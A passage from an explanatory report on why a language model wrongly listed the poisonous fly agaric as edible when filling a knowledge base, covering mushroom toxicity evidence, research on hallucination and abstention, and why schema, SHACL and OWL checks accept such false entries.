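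Klimaszyk and Rzymski (2018), in *The Yellow Knight Fights Back*, defend the mushroom. They surveyed 1,545 Polish foragers, more than half of whom ate it. Seven reported ill effects, none involving the muscles. The researchers also gave ten volunteers a 300-gram serving, after confirming the species by DNA, and blood tests over the following week showed no significant change. They point out that the evidence in the poisoning cases was mostly the patients' own accounts of what they had eaten. At the time, Polish law listed the species as edible.

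This is reassuring about a single meal but is weak evidence about the original cases, in which people had eaten large amounts for several days in a row. The volunteers were healthy and already picked the mushroom for themselves, and a survey of foragers can't include people who died from eating it.

Nieminen and Mustonen (2020), in *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species*, find no consensus on whether the yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) is edible. Mice that ate large doses of it had raised levels of an enzyme that indicates muscle damage, but so did mice that ate chanterelles or porcini. The name also covers a group of mushrooms that only genetic analysis can reliably tell apart. Nieminen and Mustonen think it very likely that mushrooms indistinguishable from the safe forms have poisoned people. If so, the entry "Tricholoma equestre, is a, edible mushroom" is unclear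 about which mushroom it means, as well as whether that mushroom is edible. A 2024 review, *The Anticancer Potential of Edible Mushrooms*, still describes the species as controversial.

The evidence is stronger against *Paxillus involutus*, the brown roll-rim. People once ate it widely, but it is now officially classed as dangerously poisonous. *Fatal Immunohaemolysis after the Consumption of the Poison Pax Mushroom* (Stöver, Haberl and colleagues, 2019) describes a man who had eaten it often for ten years, apparently without harm. He became ill about three hours after another meal of it and died four days later. In this rare reaction, the immune system destroys the patient's own red blood cells, probably because earlier meals have sensitised it. The researchers found 14 earlier cases, six of them fatal.

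Nobody has identified a toxin, and both patients Stöver and colleagues describe had other conditions that could have caused the reaction. But a mycologist identified the mushroom in one patient's stomach and in the other's leftovers, which is much better evidence than most yellow knight cases have. The man had cooked his mushrooms, so undercooking doesn't explain his death.

### Repeating a source faithfully

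A model can produce a dangerous entry about the brown roll-rim (*Paxillus involutus*) by repeating a published claim. *First report of Cladobotryum verticillatum (Ascomycota, Hypocreaceae) causing cobweb disease on Paxillus involutus* (An, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calls the species "an important edible mushroom", and its references include a 2010 checklist of edible fungi in China. The paper is about a disease of the mushroom and mentions its use as food only in passing.

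A program that extracted facts from this paper could correctly record "Paxillus involutus, is a, edible mushroom" but would probably omit the first half of the source sentence, which warns of severe reactions when people cook the mushroom improperly. A reviewer comparing the entry with the paper would find that they agree. A model answering from memory could make the same error if its training data contained enough old field guides.

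Such an entry is faithful to its source, but it is still an on-topic falsehood if the class means "safe to eat".

### False, outdated, disputed or unsupported

A reviewer who can only mark entries right or wrong has to treat all these mushrooms alike. Four verdicts would separate them:

- False: good evidence contradicts the entry. An example is the fly agaric in a class of mushrooms that are safe with ordinary cooking.
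- Outdated: respectable sources once supported the entry, and later evidence or events overturned it. The brown roll-rim belongs here.
- Disputed: qualified people who know the evidence still disagree, as they do about the yellow knight.
- Unsupported but possibly true: nobody has good evidence either way, which is the position for most North American species.

Some outdated entries were true when written. For example, Tokyo was the latest host of the Summer Olympics until the Paris Games. Other cases depend on what a word means. The brown roll-rim, a mushroom once listed as edible, was already poisonous before doctors began to report deaths. The old entry was therefore always false if "edible" means safe, although people had good reason to believe it, but it was true at first if "edible" means "approved by an authority". A newer source is the remedy for both the Olympics entry and the mushroom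 entry.

Disputes can be about wording or about facts. Specifying the preparation resolves much of the argument over the fly agaric. The argument over the yellow knight would remain even with a precise definition of "safe", because researchers don't know whether the mushroom caused the illnesses.

The fourth verdict matters for counting errors. An entry with no evidence behind it is undesirable in a knowledge base, but a reviewer who marks it false also makes a claim without evidence.

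### What happens to doubtful cases in a two-valued class

Many systems have no place to record doubt. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) is a dataset that students and researchers often use to practise classification. It describes 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, based on an Audubon Society field guide. The guide had three categories: definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and "of unknown edibility and not recommended". The dataset combines the unknown category with the poisonous one, leaving only two labels. The *Secondary Mushroom Dataset*, with 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms based on 173 species, does the same.

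Labeling doubtful mushrooms "poisonous" is the right way to err for someone deciding what to eat, because avoiding a safe species is far less harmful than eating a deadly one. But "poisonous" in these datasets therefore means "not known to be safe", and the labels don't show which mushrooms were doubtful. Anyone who treats the labels as facts about toxicity could end up with false entries that list harmless species as poisonous.

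KGFiller errs in the dangerous direction, since its schema makes any doubtful species edible.

More categories help. *Mushrooms traded as food*, a Nordic Council of Ministers publication, assesses the risks of more than 100 species and uses four guidance lists. A knowledge base could also store the missing conditions, such as "safe after boiling if the cook discards the water", or "listed as edible under Polish law in 2018". The entry about Polish law stays true whatever toxicologists discover later. But a program that plans menus has to decide whether to serve the mushroom, so its designers need a rule for doubtful cases, and the obvious choice would be to exclude them.

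### Is falsity then a matter of opinion?

One could object that if "edible" has so many readings, calling an entry false just expresses a preference for one of them. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, is a good test of this objection:

| Species | Safe raw? | Safe after suitable preparation? | A traditional food somewhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morel | No | Yes, for most people | Yes |
| Fly agaric | No | Yes, if boiled and drained | Yes |
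| Yellow knight | Not established | Disputed | Yes |
| Brown roll-rim | No | No | Yes |
| Death cap | No | No | No |

The death cap's toxins, called amatoxins, survive cooking. Rubel and Arora, who want guides to list the fly agaric as edible, say no normal cooking or processing can detoxify the death cap, and Viess agrees. Public Citizen reports that Rhode Island considers the whole *Amanita* genus, including its edible species, too risky for commercial sale.

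An entry that calls death caps edible is false on any reasonable reading, because people planning a meal take "edible" to mean safe to eat. The entry would be true if the word meant only that a person can swallow the mushroom and enjoy the taste, since people do eat death caps by mistake and survivors often say they were delicious.

Gemma's entry is less clearly false than the same entry about a death cap would have been, because it can be read as true if the mushroom is boiled and the water thrown away. But neither the question nor the entry included that instruction.

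## Why models state what they can recognise as false

Gemma listed *Amanita muscaria* as edible but called it poisonous when Ciatto and colleagues asked directly, so missing knowledge alone does not explain the false entry.

Chance isn't a good explanation either, because Gemma ran at a low temperature (0.1, the default setting). At a temperature of 1, the program picks words in proportion to the probabilities that the model gives them. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T, which is 10 for Gemma, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the most likely word has a probability of 15% and the runner-up has 10%. The program picks the most likely word 1.5 times as often as the runner-up at a temperature of 1, and about 58 times as often (1.5 to the power of 10) at 0.1.

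Chance plays a larger part when two words are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 15% and 14%, the program picks the likelier word only about twice as often as the other, even at a temperature of 0.1. But if the model gives a poisonous species nearly the same probability as the best edible one, that also needs explaining.

### Listing and judging are different tasks

A language model has to pick one name out of thousands to list an edible mushroom, but it only has to choose between yes and no to judge whether a named mushroom is edible. Nothing in the model's design forces the two answers to agree, because each prompt produces its own set of probabilities.

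Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often a model's answers agree with its own judgements of those answers. In one of their examples, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the answer to 7+8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. For trivia questions, they had a model write one correct answer and one misleading answer, then choose the correct one in a separate prompt. They randomised the order of the options so that a model couldn't do well by always choosing the first. A random choice would match the answer the model had written as correct 50% of the time.

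| Model | Agreement on trivia questions | Average over all tasks tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 79.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9% | 59.9% |

The averages are low mainly because of unusual tasks, such as changing one number in an equation to reach a given total. The trivia column is more relevant to a knowledge base. Even there, GPT-4 contradicted itself on about one question in twenty, and Alpaca-30B, a small open model, on one in five.

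When a model's completion of a sentence conflicts with its judgment of the same claim, the judgment can be wrong. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Olives are fruit, so the error was in the judgment.

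Further training can narrow the gap. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on its own answers, keeping only those where its two responses agreed, and raised its consistency from 60% to 93%. Accuracy also improved, although nobody had told the model which answers were right.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like KGFiller's list questions in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. They had models complete the sentence "An example of a … is a …" for ten everyday categories, such as furniture, and also asked them whether each candidate was a kind of the category. For each task, they used AUROC to measure how well the model's probabilities separated true members from false ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true member scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

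Gemma-2-9B, a later relative of the Gemma model that KGFiller used, scored 94.9% when judging whether items were members of a category and 66.9% when giving examples. Its probabilities for giving an example only weakly reflected its ability to tell members from non-members. The newer Qwen-3.5-9B scored 95.6% when judging and 73.5% when giving examples, even after a correction that had helped Gemma.

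However, these scores cover every candidate, including true members that a model would almost never mention, so a model could score 67% and still always give a correct example first. The researchers say they didn't show an effect on a model's top answer, which is where the error occurred in the mushroom example.

### When a famous name outweighs the question

Models state answers they can recognise as false partly because they are more likely to produce common names. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but people write about helium far more often, so a model asked for a noble gas is much more likely to name helium. An answer's probability depends on both how well it fits the question and how common it is in general. A model asked for an edible mushroom could therefore name the fly agaric, which is poisonous but very famous.

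The 2026 study by Rodriguez and colleagues includes a correction for this. It compares the probability of an answer when someone requests a correct example with its probability when someone requests an incorrect one:

corrected score = log p(answer, correct example requested) − log p(answer, incorrect example requested)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives the fly agaric a probability of 3% when asked for an edible mushroom and 30% when asked for a wrong answer to the same question. For the horn of plenty, a less famous edible species, suppose the figures are 1% and 0.01%. The uncorrected probabilities favour the fly agaric by three to one. The correction divides the first probability by the second, which gives 0.1 for the fly agaric and 100 for the horn of plenty, so the edible species ranks far higher.

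In the category experiment, this correction raised Gemma-2-9B's example-generation score from 66.9% to 81.2%. This is good evidence that common names distort what a model lists, but weaker evidence that a model neglects a qualifier such as "edible", because the experiment used categories without qualifiers.

A model could also give a famous but wrong name because it writes names piece by piece and can't go back to change an earlier piece. The genus *Amanita* has some edible species, so starting an answer with "Amanita" isn't yet a mistake. But the most likely next word may then be "muscaria", because it is the best-known species. This is speculation, as nobody has published Gemma's probabilities for that answer.

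Other research shows that familiar patterns can override what is in the prompt. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) took four ordinary business processes and made versions with the steps reversed or shuffled. In the reversed sales process, the company starts by confirming the order and ends by receiving the customer's inquiry. Ten language models then had to turn each description into a formal model of the process.

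The ten models produced 80 results from the altered descriptions. In 27 clear cases, the result was closest to the normal process, even though the description contradicted it. When the researchers gave the models records of events instead of descriptions, the same error occurred in 20 of 80 cases. Telling the models to ignore their background knowledge reduced these errors to 13 and 10 cases, respectively.

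A model could do well on ordinary descriptions and still follow altered ones poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average similarity to the correct process for ordinary descriptions, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but it averaged 0.33 for the reversed descriptions and 0.11 for the shuffled ones. The researchers found no direct relationship between a model's size and how well it followed the altered descriptions.

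In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of similar errors, using questions whose prompts contained the necessary facts as a graph or table written out as text. They link the errors to two parts of the network. Attention, which determines how much each part of the text influences the next word, concentrated on superficial cues in the structure and gave too little weight to the rest of the context. The feed-forward layers, which process the representation of each word, failed to tie the output to the supplied facts, and the model relied instead on what it had learned in training. The feed-forward problem was consistent, while the attention pattern varied more between tasks.

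The models in both studies were given the right information, but KGFiller gave Gemma no facts about mushrooms. Only the word "edible" in the prompt could have excluded the fly agaric. The studies make it more plausible that a strong association could override that word, but they don't show that this happened with Gemma.

### Training and scoring that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most formal explanation of false answers. It argues that learning from text leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none, and that the usual ways of scoring models then discourage developers from removing these falsehoods.

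The mathematical part of the argument links producing statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model's verdict on each statement comes from its probabilities. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The theorem is:

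err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classes as valid and the share of the training text those statements make up. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small. The factor of 2 makes sense if you consider a model that can't tell true from false at all. It gets half the test wrong, but nearly everything it produces is false if there are many more false statements than true ones.

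Birthdays make a convenient example. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 800 people out of 1,000, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the other 200. For each person there are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". (The version of the theorem for questions uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong ones, but here these are the same for everyone.)

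1. For the 800 known birthdays, the model gives the right date a probability of 1, so it classifies every statement correctly.
2. For the other 200, each date has a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes every date as invalid, including the right one.
3. It therefore gets 20% of the true statements wrong and none of the false ones. True statements make up half the test, so err_iiv is 10%.
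4. The model gives 80% of its probability to statements it classes as valid, and these also make up 80% of the training text, so δ is 0.
5. The bound is 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%.

The actual error rate would be just under 20%, because the model would occasionally guess a date correctly.

A model can't work out arbitrary facts from a pattern. The theory predicts that the rate of false answers after the first stage of training will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If that share is 20% and there are 100 million training examples, the exact theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a well-calibrated model.

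This part of the argument doesn't explain the mushroom error well. Nearly every field guide lists the fly agaric as poisonous, so this fact is unlikely to appear only once in training data. In the later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that models rarely get countries' capitals wrong, because these appear repeatedly in training data. The same reasoning suggests that Gemma should have got the fly agaric right.

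The bound is also weak for questions with many right answers. If someone asks for one edible mushroom, and there are as many right names as plausible wrong ones, then |V|/|E| is 1. Since err_iiv can't be much more than one half, the bound falls to about zero and puts no useful limit on the error rate.

Gemma's correct answer to the direct question doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's "verdict" is calculated from the probabilities of the model's statements. That verdict can be wrong even when the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly.

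After the first stage of training, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a model that is 30% sure of an answer averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining.

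*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 3-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% sure. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 3), so abstaining would be better.

The 2026 paper tested this with four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

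*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests than for open questions. A random guess has a decent chance of earning a point on a multiple-choice test, but a guess at an open question, like those KGFiller used, is unlikely to earn one unless the model has some idea of the answer.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that incentives matter. In its experiments, moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

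Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, is more sceptical about stating the penalty in the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a range that includes the size of the Gemma model KGFiller used. The prompt's wording strongly affected how often the models abstained, while the threshold had almost no effect. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered the abstention rate.

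One possible reason is that the models had no good estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon stated in each prompt the probability that a candidate answer was correct, along with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So better estimates alone would probably not have been enough to make these models follow the rule. The result may not hold for larger models, since the leading models in the 2026 paper did respond to the threshold.

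### Questions that leave no room for doubt

If prompt wording can change a model's abstention rate from 20% to 91%, KGFiller's wording could matter too. Its list questions never mentioned the option of leaving out doubtful names. Two of the four variants ended with "names only", which discourages a warning such as "poisonous unless boiled". A model could still have left out the fly agaric, but it had no good way to include the mushroom with a warning.

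The other two variants allowed comments, but KGFiller's parser extracts names, so a warning in the reply might not have reached the knowledge base.

A question can also lead a model into an error by assuming something false. If someone asks which mushrooms cure a disease that no mushroom cures, any answer that names one is wrong. The request for edible mushrooms doesn't have this problem, because there are plenty to list.

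The fly agaric error doesn't fit another possible explanation, that a model runs out of good answers and pads the list with bad ones. Padding should appear towards the end of a list, but Gemma gave the fly agaric as its first suggestion. KGFiller also didn't require a particular number of names. Padding could easily happen with a narrow class, though.

### Ignorance, and errors despite knowledge

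Some false answers come from ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes this pattern as typical of models that lack the relevant knowledge, since they have no stable answer to repeat.

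Other false answers come from a model that can give the right answer to a different question. Gemma's mushroom error seems to be one of these. Such errors need a different remedy from those caused by ignorance. Teaching a model more facts about mushrooms would help if it lacked them, but Gemma could already say that the fly agaric is poisonous.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to separate the causes of false answers with 9,448 test questions. They use four categories:

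- Missing knowledge: the model never learned the fact.
- Wrong knowledge: what it learned is incorrect or out of date.
- Reasoning errors: it has the facts but combines them badly.
- Instruction errors: it has the knowledge and can reason with it, but its answer breaks a condition that the user set.

The mushroom error fits the last category best, if "edible" counts as a condition. The entry is a factual error, but Wu and colleagues classify errors by cause, and Gemma's direct answer suggests that it had the fact and failed to apply the condition. Their tests of this category mostly involve conditions such as length, format and language, so they don't show how often models break a condition like "edible".

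Most of the 24 models tested had relatively low error rates for missing knowledge. They differed much more in their error rates for wrong knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall error rate, at 13.9%. Common remedies often reduced errors in one category but increased them in another.

However, PRISM assigns the categories to questions in advance. If a model fails a question designed to test wrong knowledge, the failure counts as wrong knowledge, even if the model would have answered a different wording correctly. To find errors that a model makes despite knowing the fact, researchers have to test each model on the same fact in more than one way, as Ciatto and colleagues did with the mushroom.

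In a high-certainty error, the model gives a false answer a high probability. These errors are a problem for any check that relies on uncertainty. They can occur even when the model has the right knowledge, so a high probability does not prove that the model lacks a better answer.

Later training may make this worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct answers, and found it was 9 percentage points higher after training on preferences between answers than at the previous stage.

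Gemma's low temperature setting makes it likely that the fly agaric was at or near the top of the model's ranking, but it doesn't show how confident the model was, so it isn't enough to classify the mushroom as a high-certainty error. In the example at the start of this section, the most likely word had a probability of only 15%, and the low temperature still made the program choose it over the second most likely word almost every time.

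### Which mechanisms could explain the mushroom

Ciatto and colleagues recorded the contradiction but did not test any of these mechanisms, which is reasonable for a paper about filling knowledge bases. Any explanation of the contradiction is therefore a guess.

The most likely cause seems to be a strong association between mushrooms and a famous name, which explains why Gemma listed this species. The gap between listing and judging fits the case closely, but it mostly describes the contradiction and doesn't explain why this species was listed. The wording of the questions may have made a warning less likely. A habit of guessing is the weakest candidate, because Gemma apparently had the right information and could have listed a safer mushroom.

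Several mechanisms could have worked together. Gemma's weights are public, so researchers could test them separately:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing and judging disagree | Ask Gemma, in several wordings, whether each mushroom it listed is edible | It consistently rejects names from its own list |
| A famous name outweighs "edible" | Compare the probability of *Amanita muscaria* in requests for edible mushrooms and for any mushrooms | The probability hardly changes |
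| The wording leaves no room for doubt | Repeat the request, inviting warnings and the omission of doubtful species | The fly agaric disappears or comes with a warning |
| Later training encourages guessing | Compare Gemma with the version from before that training | The error is much more common in the later version |

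## Why format, type and consistency checks accept a false entry

Software sits between a model's answer and the knowledge base, so a designer can add checks there. Three kinds are cheap because they need no knowledge of mushrooms. A format check tests whether a program can parse the output and find the required fields. A type check tests whether each value is of a kind that the schema allows in that place. A consistency check tests whether the entries and the schema's rules contradict one another. "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom" passes all three. (The code below is a simplified illustration and isn't KGFiller's own.)

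### The format check

Many programs have models answer in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label:

```json
{
  "subject": "Amanita muscaria",
  "relation": "is a",
  "object": "edible mushroom"
}
```

A JSON Schema sets rules for such a record. This one requires three fields, allows no others, and accepts only listed relations and classes:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["subject", "relation", "object"],
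  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "subject":  { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "relation": { "enum": ["is a"] },
    "object":   { "enum": ["edible mushroom", "herb", "infusion"] }
  }
}
```

The check would reject a refusal in plain prose, a record without a subject, or a misspelt class. It accepts the mushroom entry because "Amanita muscaria" is a piece of text at least one character long.

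Developers can also enforce a schema while the model is writing, a method called constrained decoding. At each step, the software sets the probability of any next word that would make the output invalid to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the fly agaric a probability of 3% and the horn of plenty 1%, and half of its total probability goes to words that would break the format. Removing those words doubles the two figures to 6% and 2%. The fly agaric is still three times as likely, because both names fit the schema.

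A designer could replace the free-text subject with a list of permitted species, which would rule out the fly agaric. But someone would first have to decide which species belong on the list, and the program was meant to get that answer from the model.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between valid format and correct values. They gave 21 models a question, a JSON schema and, unlike in Gemma's case, a text that contained the right answer. They then compared each value in the output with a reference answer. The texts were Wikipedia passages, documents converted from images, and meeting transcripts.

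| Texts | Model with the most correct values | Answers that passed the schema check | Correct values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Converted documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its answers fully matched the reference. In one error from the meetings, a target market of "15 to 35 years" became "25 to 35", which any schema that requires text in that field would accept.

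The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", as do correct values in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score on the Wikipedia passages rises from 82.5% to 88.7%, still 11 points below its pass rate. Reference answers can also be wrong, and *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports major errors in the reference answers of every earlier structured-output dataset it examined. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures may understate what these models can do.

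Singh and colleagues tried constrained decoding with three models on the meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, and its pass rate also rose, from 86.0% to 95.6%. Since invalid answers scored zero, part of its gain may have come from better formatting alone.

### The type check

Knowledge bases often store entries in RDF, a standard way of writing triples. In the version below, "a" means "is a", and "ex:" marks names that belong to this example. A second false entry lists the fly agaric as an ingredient of risotto.

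```turtle
ex:EdibleMushroom   rdfs:subClassOf  ex:Edible .
ex:AmanitaMuscaria  a                ex:Fungus , ex:EdibleMushroom .
ex:AmanitaMuscaria  ex:ingredientOf  ex:MushroomRisotto .
```

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a language for writing rules about such data. It comes from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards. Each set of rules is a "shape". One of these shapes requires every edible mushroom to be a fungus, and the other requires every ingredient to be edible:

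```turtle
ex:MushroomShape    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass       ex:EdibleMushroom ;
    sh:class             ex:Fungus .

ex:IngredientShape  a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetSubjectsOf  ex:ingredientOf ;
    sh:class             ex:Edible .
```

W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft of the next version, defines the "sh:class" rule exactly. The validator reports a violation for each value that is not an instance of the required class in the data. So if somebody had entered Paris as a city and a model then listed it as an edible mushroom, the validator would report that Paris is not a fungus. The fly agaric is a fungus, so the report has no violations:

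```turtle
[] a sh:ValidationReport ;
   sh:conforms true .
```

The risotto entry passes only because of the first false entry. Without "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom", the validator would report that the risotto has an inedible ingredient. One false entry can therefore prevent a check from catching another.

The validator's result also depends on who entered the types. If "is a fungus" comes from a register of species, the validator can catch an entry where the model lists a city instead of a fungus. But if the model also supplies the types, it could label Paris a fungus, and the validator would accept the entry.

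Some programs use domain and range rules to infer types rather than check them. The domain of "ingredient of" is the class its subjects belong to, here "Edible", and its range is the class its objects belong to, here "Recipe". If nobody has classified an ingredient as edible, such a program concludes that it is edible instead of rejecting the entry. Given only "Amanita muscaria, ingredient of, mushroom risotto", it would wrongly classify Amanita muscaria as edible.

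Some systems have a language model fix the violations that a validator finds. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes such a system for a knowledge graph of models used in materials science. A SHACL check found that the entry for the model AlchemBERT didn't specify a pre-training dataset. A language model with access to the original sources added the missing triple, and a second validation confirmed that the violation was gone. If the rule only requires a dataset to be present, naming the wrong dataset would also have removed the violation.

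### Real codes in the wrong place

In medical coding, hospitals translate phrases in patients' notes into codes from a fixed vocabulary. A language model doing this work can give a real code for the wrong condition. Checking that the code is in the vocabulary catches invented codes but not this error.

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested three models with SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms. Each SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. Most of the badly formed codes in the study had the wrong check digit.

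In one test, the researchers marked the phrases in hospital discharge summaries and had the models supply only the codes. They report how many codes didn't exist in the US edition and how many were right, and the remainder gives the middle column:

| Model | Right code | Real code, wrong meaning | Code not in the edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |
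| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |

For all three models, a perfect lookup would have left more than two thirds of the errors in place. The middle column probably overstates the serious errors, because Born and colleagues work for a company that sells coding software and used that software to produce many of the reference codes. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison in the software's favour. A model that chose a slightly broader code than the software did would count as wrong.

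They also tried giving the models five real candidates for each phrase, retrieved from an index of SNOMED CT names. Almost all the codes the models gave were then in the edition, but only 16% to 20% of their answers were right. These models had to find the phrases themselves, so the result isn't comparable with the table. The right code may also have been missing from many of the lists of five.

A code can also be real but come from the wrong vocabulary. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a code for maximum tumour size from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. A lookup in SNOMED CT would catch this error, but a program that accepted any known medical code would miss it.

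Other studies found the same kind of error. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* looked at brain tumour surgery and found that the models' most common error was applying a real code for cranioplasty, a repair of the skull. A detailed description of the surgeon putting back the patient's own piece of skull seems to have triggered it. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on primary care codes and found that most of them invented almost no codes, possibly because the prompts included search results. The models still tended to be overconfident, and some chose a code even for an unintelligible phrase.

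By contrast, *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* describes a specially trained model that produced codes such as "CDT-K0409", which resemble dental codes but don't exist. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* found that further training reduced most types of error, but in some cases the models chose the wrong level of specificity more often, apparently because they attempted more specific codes.

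For some vocabularies, a format check is almost no help in catching false entries. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked two models for the identifiers of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs of disease. The prompt specified the format, "HP:" followed by seven digits. GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 8.8% of the terms and Llama 3.1 for 9.3%. These figures don't separate wrong identifiers that belong to another term from those that belong to none. The models did best on terms that researchers use often. For terms that nobody had used to describe a disease, 0.3% of the identifiers were right.

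### The consistency check

A consistency check compares an entry with the rest of the knowledge base. The usual tool is a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements in OWL, W3C's language for ontologies. A knowledge base is consistent if all its statements can be true together under some assignment of a set of things to each class and a thing to each name.

Suppose a model lists chicken of the woods, a mushroom, under both "edible mushroom" and "poultry". A disjointness rule is a rule that two classes have no members in common. If the schema includes one for mushrooms and poultry, these statements cannot all be true, and the reasoner reports a contradiction.

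If a schema has no rule that excludes something, a false entry may have nothing to contradict. Suppose a schema contains only subclasses and relations with a domain and range. All its entries would be true in a world with one object that belongs to every class, has every relation to itself (it is its own ingredient, for example), and is what every name refers to. OWL allows two names for the same thing unless a statement rules it out, so the knowledge base is consistent. Ciatto and colleagues describe a food schema with subclasses and an "ingredientOf" relation, and they mention no disjointness rules. A reasoner using such a schema would accept an entry that classifies chemotherapy as a herbal tea.

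OWL also uses the **open-world assumption**, under which a statement missing from the knowledge base is unknown, not false. If nobody has entered that the fly agaric is poisonous, the reasoner doesn't infer that it is safe, but it also finds no contradiction if someone enters "edible". This assumption suits a knowledge base that is always incomplete. Passengers read a train timetable under the opposite, **closed-world assumption**, taking a missing train to mean that there isn't one. *Shapes Constraint Language* (Bonino, 2022), a set of university slides, lists the closed-world assumption as a feature of SHACL.

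The difference matters for a rule such as "every edible mushroom has a safety source". If the fly agaric is listed as edible without a source, an OWL reasoner finds no contradiction, because it infers that a source exists but has not been entered yet. A SHACL validator reports a missing value, which is more useful because it makes someone supply a source. But the chanterelle would also fail until someone supplied one, and a rule that only requires a source to be present would accept an irrelevant one.

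### Why the verdicts have to match

The examples so far could have had badly chosen rules, so it helps to set out the general argument.

1. A format check's verdict depends only on the form of an entry, a type check's on the kinds of thing it names, and a consistency check's on the other entries and the schema.
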